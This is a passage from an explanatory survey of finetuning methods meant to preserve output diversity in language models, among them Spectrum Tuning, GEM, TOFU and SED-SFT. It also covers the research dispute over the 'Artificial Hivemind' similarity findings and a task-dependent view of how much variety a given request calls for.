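They also trained the models on five kinds of random choice, such as picking a fruit, country, date or occupation, and tested them on a sixth. Variety in the untrained category rose for all three models, though for fruits and countries it rose much more when training had included that category. In invented biographies, a tuned Llama 2 model used four times as many different first names and three times as many different birthplaces as it had before tuning.

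*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader mixture of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Each training example contains a task description followed by many answers from the same source in random order. The answers might be one person's opinions or a series of poems in the same form. Only the answers count toward the loss. The model does best on the first answer by spreading its probability over everything plausible, and it can use the earlier answers to adjust its predictions for later ones. Training makes a single pass over the data to avoid memorization.

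On test tasks from separate sources, the tuned models predicted people's answers with a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Conventional instruction tuning raised the loss. For individual answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma 3 12B had a loss of 1.50 as a base model, 4.10 in its developer's chat version and 1.36 after Spectrum Tuning. All three versions had an accuracy of 40% to 43%, so the chat version's main problem was that it assigned far too much probability to its guesses. Spectrum Tuning replaces the chat roles with a description, an input and an output, so its models complement a chat assistant rather than replace one.

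The variety in the data also has to be of the right kind. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, paired each question with K wordings of the same correct answer and averaged the loss over them:

L = −(1/K) Σₖ log p(yₖ | x)

With this average, a prompt with many answers counts no more than a prompt with few. Such data teaches a model to say one thing in several ways, which would not help someone who wants different stories. But it suited the researchers, who wanted to detect false answers by checking whether a model contradicts itself. Before the training, this check had failed on about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on one dataset because the model gave the same reply ten times. After the training, wrong answers varied more in meaning, while the meaning of right answers mostly stayed the same. On trivia questions, the detection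 score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.778 to 0.807, compared with 0.775 after ordinary SFT. The gains were less consistent elsewhere, and ordinary SFT did better for Mistral 7B on questions about Wikipedia passages.

### GEM: keeping alternatives when the data has only one answer

A developer who has one answer per prompt and no means of collecting more can change the loss instead. Li and colleagues, whose "I like coffee" example showed how ordinary SFT suppresses "tea", proposed such a loss in 2024 and called it GEM, for Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization. If p is the distribution of the data and f that of the model, GEM looks for the f that minimizes

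KL(f‖p) − γ H(f)

The divergence is called reverse KL because ordinary SFT in effect minimizes KL(p‖f). It penalizes the model for giving answers that are rare in the data. H is the entropy of the model's answers, and γ determines how much the objective favors variety. The best solution is

f(y) ∝ p(y)^β, with β = 1 / (1 + γ)

The experiments use a β of 0.7. At this value, if two answers make up 90% and 10% of the data, the ideal model assigns them probabilities of 82% and 18%.

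Developers can't compute this objective directly, because it requires the data's probability for answers that never occur in the data. The researchers get around the problem with a second distribution, q, which is a sharpened copy of the model's own and needs no separate network:

q(y) ∝ f(y)^(1/β)

If y* is the token in the training example, the loss is

L = Σ q(y) log f(y) − log f(y*)

Each step treats q as fixed. It raises the logit of y* in proportion to 1 − q(y*) and lowers the logit of every other token y in proportion to q(y). At β = 1, q equals f, so the method becomes ordinary SFT.

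Suppose the model gives "coffee" a probability of 80%, "tea" 15% and "gravel" 5%, and the training example contains "coffee". Ordinary SFT raises the logit of "coffee" in proportion to 0.20 and lowers the others in proportion to 0.15 and 0.05. GEM raises "coffee" in proportion to 0.10 and lowers the others in proportion to 0.08 and 0.02. GEM's updates weaken once the example's token leads, so "tea" keeps its probability for longer, but so does "gravel", because the loss doesn't distinguish good alternatives from bad ones.

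Li and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, and the average entropy of the model's predictions was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with ordinary SFT. Single answers were about equally good with both methods, but GEM did better when the model could try repeatedly. Given 100 attempts at each programming problem, the model solved 82.5% of the problems at least once with GEM and 75.5% with SFT. When a reward model picked the best of 32 chat answers, the win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher with GEM. GEM also reduced forgetting. Ordinary SFT lowered the average score on six general tests by 1.5 points, while GEM lowered it by 0.3.

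Klypa and Cherednichenko later proved that a GEM training step is the same as an ordinary SFT step on the model's probabilities sharpened to a temperature of β. If training ran to its optimum, GEM would therefore match ordinary SFT sampled at a temperature of 1/β, or about 1.4. Real finetuning stops much earlier, so the results can differ.

### TOFU: more weight for rare patterns

Klypa and Cherednichenko blame the loss of variety on two separate faults. A finetuned model forgets alternatives that it knew from pretraining, and it neglects rare patterns in the finetuning data itself. GEM mainly addresses forgetting. For rare patterns they borrowed a weighting from computer vision, focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the model already predicts well. Their Tempered Focal loss (TOFU) combines the two:

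L = −g(p) · β log p_β

Here p is the model's probability for the token in the example, and p_β is the same probability after sharpening to a temperature of β. The weight is

g(p) = (1 − p)^k − k p (1 − p)^(k−1) ln p

and training treats it as fixed at each step. With k = 2, a token that the model predicts with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.03, and one it predicts with 10% has a weight of 1.22. The rare token therefore counts about 40 times as much.

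The table averages the results for the six models finetuned on Alpaca. Overlap is the Self-BLEU score (lower is more varied), and quality is a grade out of 5.

| Version | Stories: overlap | Stories: quality | Short prompts: overlap | Short prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
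| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 |

TOFU keeps most of the improvement in quality and prevents most of the added repetition. It also had the best scores on NoveltyBench, which counts answers that differ in meaning. However, its stories overlap less than they did before finetuning. There was no human target for how varied the stories should be, so it is unclear whether this is an improvement or an overcorrection.

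The drawback is easier to see in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of GSM8K problems at least once in several attempts after finetuning with TOFU, compared with 81.7% after ordinary SFT, but its average attempt succeeded only 46.8% of the time, compared with 60.1%. This trade-off makes sense before reinforcement learning, which needs some correct attempts to reward. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) tested finetuning for variety before reinforcement learning, using a loss that encourages variety only at tokens where there is room to explore. After reinforcement learning, average scores on eight math benchmarks were higher than with ordinary SFT, by 2.06 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.20 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

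### Fixes tested only on small models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading assistants of 2026.

| Fix | Model sizes tested, in billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| SFT on survey answers and programs | 2–4 |
| SED-SFT | 3–7 |
| SFT on several wordings per answer | 7–8 |
| SFT on random choices | 7–13 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 8–14 |
| TOFU | 1.5–14 |
| GEM | 3–70 |

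GEM is the exception, although its most detailed results are for the 8-billion-parameter model. The tests of SPL and DivPO, which change preference training, also used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Verbalized sampling has a better record on large models, but it doesn't change the weights. The studies of varied data don't show whether a larger model would need fewer examples to learn a varied distribution or would more easily memorize a small set of answers.

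### The dispute over how alike models are

Researchers disagree about how much repair current models need. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. The models' metaphors for time seemed to form just two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

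Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities lack a proper baseline. The original baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be closer than that, since they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. Some of the repetition is therefore real, but the 0.8 threshold exaggerates it.

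They also dispute the claim that the answers form two groups, one about rivers and one about weaving. In 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% an image related to weaving. A better description is one dominant image and a long tail of rare ones. This doesn't make the models look much more varied, because most of the rare images came from answers that listed several metaphors at once. Among answers that committed to one metaphor, 85% used a river, and the effective number of images was 1.86, below the 2 that two equal groups would give. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it was a favorable example for the original claim.

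Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cutoff for unlikely tokens to the model's confidence. Most of the similarity remained, so they argued for solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, and that changing the prompt does raise the measured scores. When the prompt cast the model as a poet known for startling images, or told it to avoid what most language models would write, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labeling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, the share of unclassifiable answers doubled, and nobody checked the quality of the answers. These results show that prompts can help, but not that they make training fixes unnecessary.

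Jiang and colleagues have since softened their text. They now describe two visible regions in a plot, present the unrelated answers only as a guide to the scale, and treat training as one part of a broader approach.

Neither side compared the models with people, so both measured C(q) in the collision ratio without knowing C(p). People have long likened time to a river, so a model that often does so may be copying them faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that a language model had written most of them. The comparisons with people that do exist, such as Parikh's one-word census and *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, suggest that models' outputs are more repetitive than people's.

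### One right sum, many good stories

For some requests, the right amount of variety is none. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types according to what a useful difference between two answers would be:

- *One correct answer* (the largest Spanish-speaking country): no difference.
- *Several correct answers* (any Spanish-speaking country): a different correct answer.
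- *Random choice* (the roll of a die): a different outcome.
- *A problem with one solution* (how many divisors 196 has): a different method that leads to the same number.
- *An open design problem* (a comfortable room that uses little energy): a different strategy.
- *A factual explanation* (why Isaac Newton is famous): a different factual perspective.
- *Creative writing* (a riddle): a different plot, tone, setting or other creative element.
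- *Advice or opinion* (a Mother's Day gift): a different view.

To check this scheme, the researchers had 22 people judge whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully. When language models were given the type of request, their judgments correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with about 0.8 for embedding distance. The researchers also use the types to ask for variety selectively. A model first classifies the request, then receives an instruction that names the kind of difference wanted, such as new solution methods for a math problem or a new genre and point of view for a story.

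The collision ratio leads to the same distinction. A sum has one right answer, so C(p) is 1, R can't be higher than 1, and any variety in the final answer is a mistake. For a story, C(p) is close to 0, and even a little repetition makes R large. Human answers are the right target for a simulated survey, but a model that reproduced people's answers to factual questions would also reproduce their misconceptions at the rate people hold them. A training set for a general assistant would therefore pair each story request with many different stories and each sum with a single result, perhaps reached by several methods.
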